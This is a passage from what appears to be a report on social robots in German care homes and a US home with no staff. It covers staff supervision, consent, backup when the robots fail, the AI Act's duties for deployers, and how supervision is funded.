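Another German home uses the same model for a different purpose. According to Worldcrunch, its two Navels engage with residents when no one else is available, and the home has a video consultation with the maker's team every two weeks. Those calls may help correct recurring faults, but they can't help a resident at the moment the robot is confusing them. The University of Siegen's *Care at the limit* takes a stricter view, holding that staff must always accompany social robots such as Pepper.

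Supervision by companions may become harder to sustain as the robots spread. heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use* reports the maker's figure of 100 Navels in daily use in care homes by March 2026. In Saxony, the charity Johanniter is testing Navel at three sites. Radio Dresden's *Sachsens Johanniter testen Roboter in der Seniorenbetreuung* says researchers will follow the project until the end of 2028 and examine whether it relieves staff. That should be long enough to see which effects last after the novelty wears off.

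Some social robots in Germany also remind residents to take their medication, according to Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026). The robot Willi recognises faces and remembers earlier conversations, although DW's *AI in nursing homes* (2026) calls the technology "far from perfect". Reminders need a different supervisor from conversation. An activity worker can tell when a chat is going badly, but she may not know that a doctor stopped one of the resident's tablets yesterday, so a nurse should be responsible for keeping the reminders up to date.

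From December 2027, the AI Act's supervision duties for deployers will probably apply to care homes that use Navel, because the robot interprets facial expressions to estimate emotions.

### A private home with no staff

Brian and Brenda Marquis turned to a robot because they could not find enough home carers. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda also has disabilities and looks after him from a motorised wheelchair, ABC News reports. A university laboratory supervises their robot, Robbie, and Brenda provides the care that complements the robot's, but no professional is in the apartment on each shift.

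In such a home, the robot should do only tasks whose failure can safely wait until help arrives. If the nearest person who can help is three hours away, a missed exercise video can wait that long. If Brian fell, Brenda might not be able to lift him, so the couple need an emergency service that answers at any hour, whether or not the robot detects the fall.

Someone outside the household also needs to be able to see when the robot has stopped, and to restart it or switch it off remotely. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that basic functions keep working when the internet connection fails, and that the system make clear which services are unavailable. For a reminder robot, this could mean sending a message to Brenda's phone that Brian has not had his lunch reminder. A printed timetable on the fridge would be a cheap backup.

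Consent is more awkward between husband and wife than between a resident and a care home. Robbie lets Brenda go out, so she benefits if Brian accepts it. A visiting nurse or social worker could ask him about the robot from time to time while Brenda is in another room. The visitor could also ask Brenda whether she wants to keep living with it, since it records her home too.

Families are also unlikely to log false alarms and breakdowns, so the supplier should record them and send the figures to whoever reviews the person's care. Since Robbie belongs to a research trial, the couple need to know who will maintain it when the trial ends. If nobody will, they should have time to arrange other help before they lose the robot.

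### Who pays for supervision?

Buying the robot may be the easier part of putting it into service. IFR notes that long-term funding for social robots is often unclear. A senior centre in Walluf, near Wiesbaden, bought a Navel robot called Max with about 35,000 euros in donations, according to EVIM's *Hallo Max*. The Evangelische Heimstiftung paid for its pilot itself. The US National Institute on Aging funds the trial in the Marquis home.

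Supervising a care robot can cost more than leasing it. Worldcrunch reports that Navel costs 28,000 euros to buy or 970 euros a month to lease. If a companion spends two hours with the robot every weekday, or about 43 hours a month, supervision costs about 1,080 euros a month at a hypothetical labour cost of 25 euros an hour. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend also budgeting for installation, training, cleaning, parts, updates and support.

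Donors would usually rather buy a robot than pay part of someone's wages. A home that accepts the gift has to pay for the supervising companion's hours from its existing budget, probably by taking money from another activity. It would do better to ask the donor to fund the first two years of supervision as well, and to decline the gift if it can't find the money.

Governments could make the same mistake on a larger scale. In October 2026, a South Korean health ministry official said the government would move gradually from smart-home pilots to supplying care robots, with public support such as vouchers, according to The Korea Daily. Kim Young-sun, the gerontologist who presented the Korean surveys, wants user education, maintenance and public support to be provided together. If a voucher covers only the robot, families who can afford it will pay someone to supervise it, and the rest will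 have to supervise it themselves. A public funder could avoid this by paying for the robot and its supervision as one service, with a monthly payment that stops if the supervision stops.
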